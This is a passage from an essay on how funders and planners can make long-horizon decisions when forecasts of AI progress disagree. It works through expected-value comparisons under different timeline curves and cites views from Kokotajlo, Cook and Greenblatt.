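| Start a 20-year program worth 1.7 times an immediate alternative | No: 0.50 × 1.7 = 0.85 | Yes: 0.70 × 1.7 = 1.19 |
| In year 10, keep saving a fund that grows by 3% a year | No: the hazard is 3.8% | Yes: the hazard is 2.5% |

Changing the format doesn't affect the first decision, but it reverses the other two. One of these curves alone is weak support for a twenty-year program or a savings plan.

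Passing this test is not enough, because both curves come from the same survey. On Kokotajlo's curve, the five-year project has only about a 50% chance of finishing in time, which lowers its value to 0.65 and reverses the first decision too. The check should include at least one forecast from people with a very different view, especially since surveys like ESPAI have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress on purely intellectual tasks.

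Small differences between forecasts may not need much attention. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a funder's best plans under median forecasts of 2027 and 2039. If the funder went from nearly certain of the later forecast to nearly certain of the earlier one, and changed plans accordingly, the model's measure of success rose by 40%. The opposite change raised it by 20%. Shifting confidence by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing, so a planner torn between the two forecasts can stop refining the odds.

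Greenblatt objects to a stricter version of this approach, in which people act only if an action looks good under every belief they consider plausible. He argues that the range of plausible beliefs is usually so wide that they would never do anything. He prefers acting on a best estimate, with extra caution where a mistake would do serious harm. That is a good way to decide when the curves disagree. Averaging the two survival probabilities for the twenty-year program gives 0.60, and 0.60 × 1.7 = 1.02, nearly a tie with the alternative. The planner could start the program but have it deliver something useful after five years, then use a newly elicited curve to decide whether to continue.
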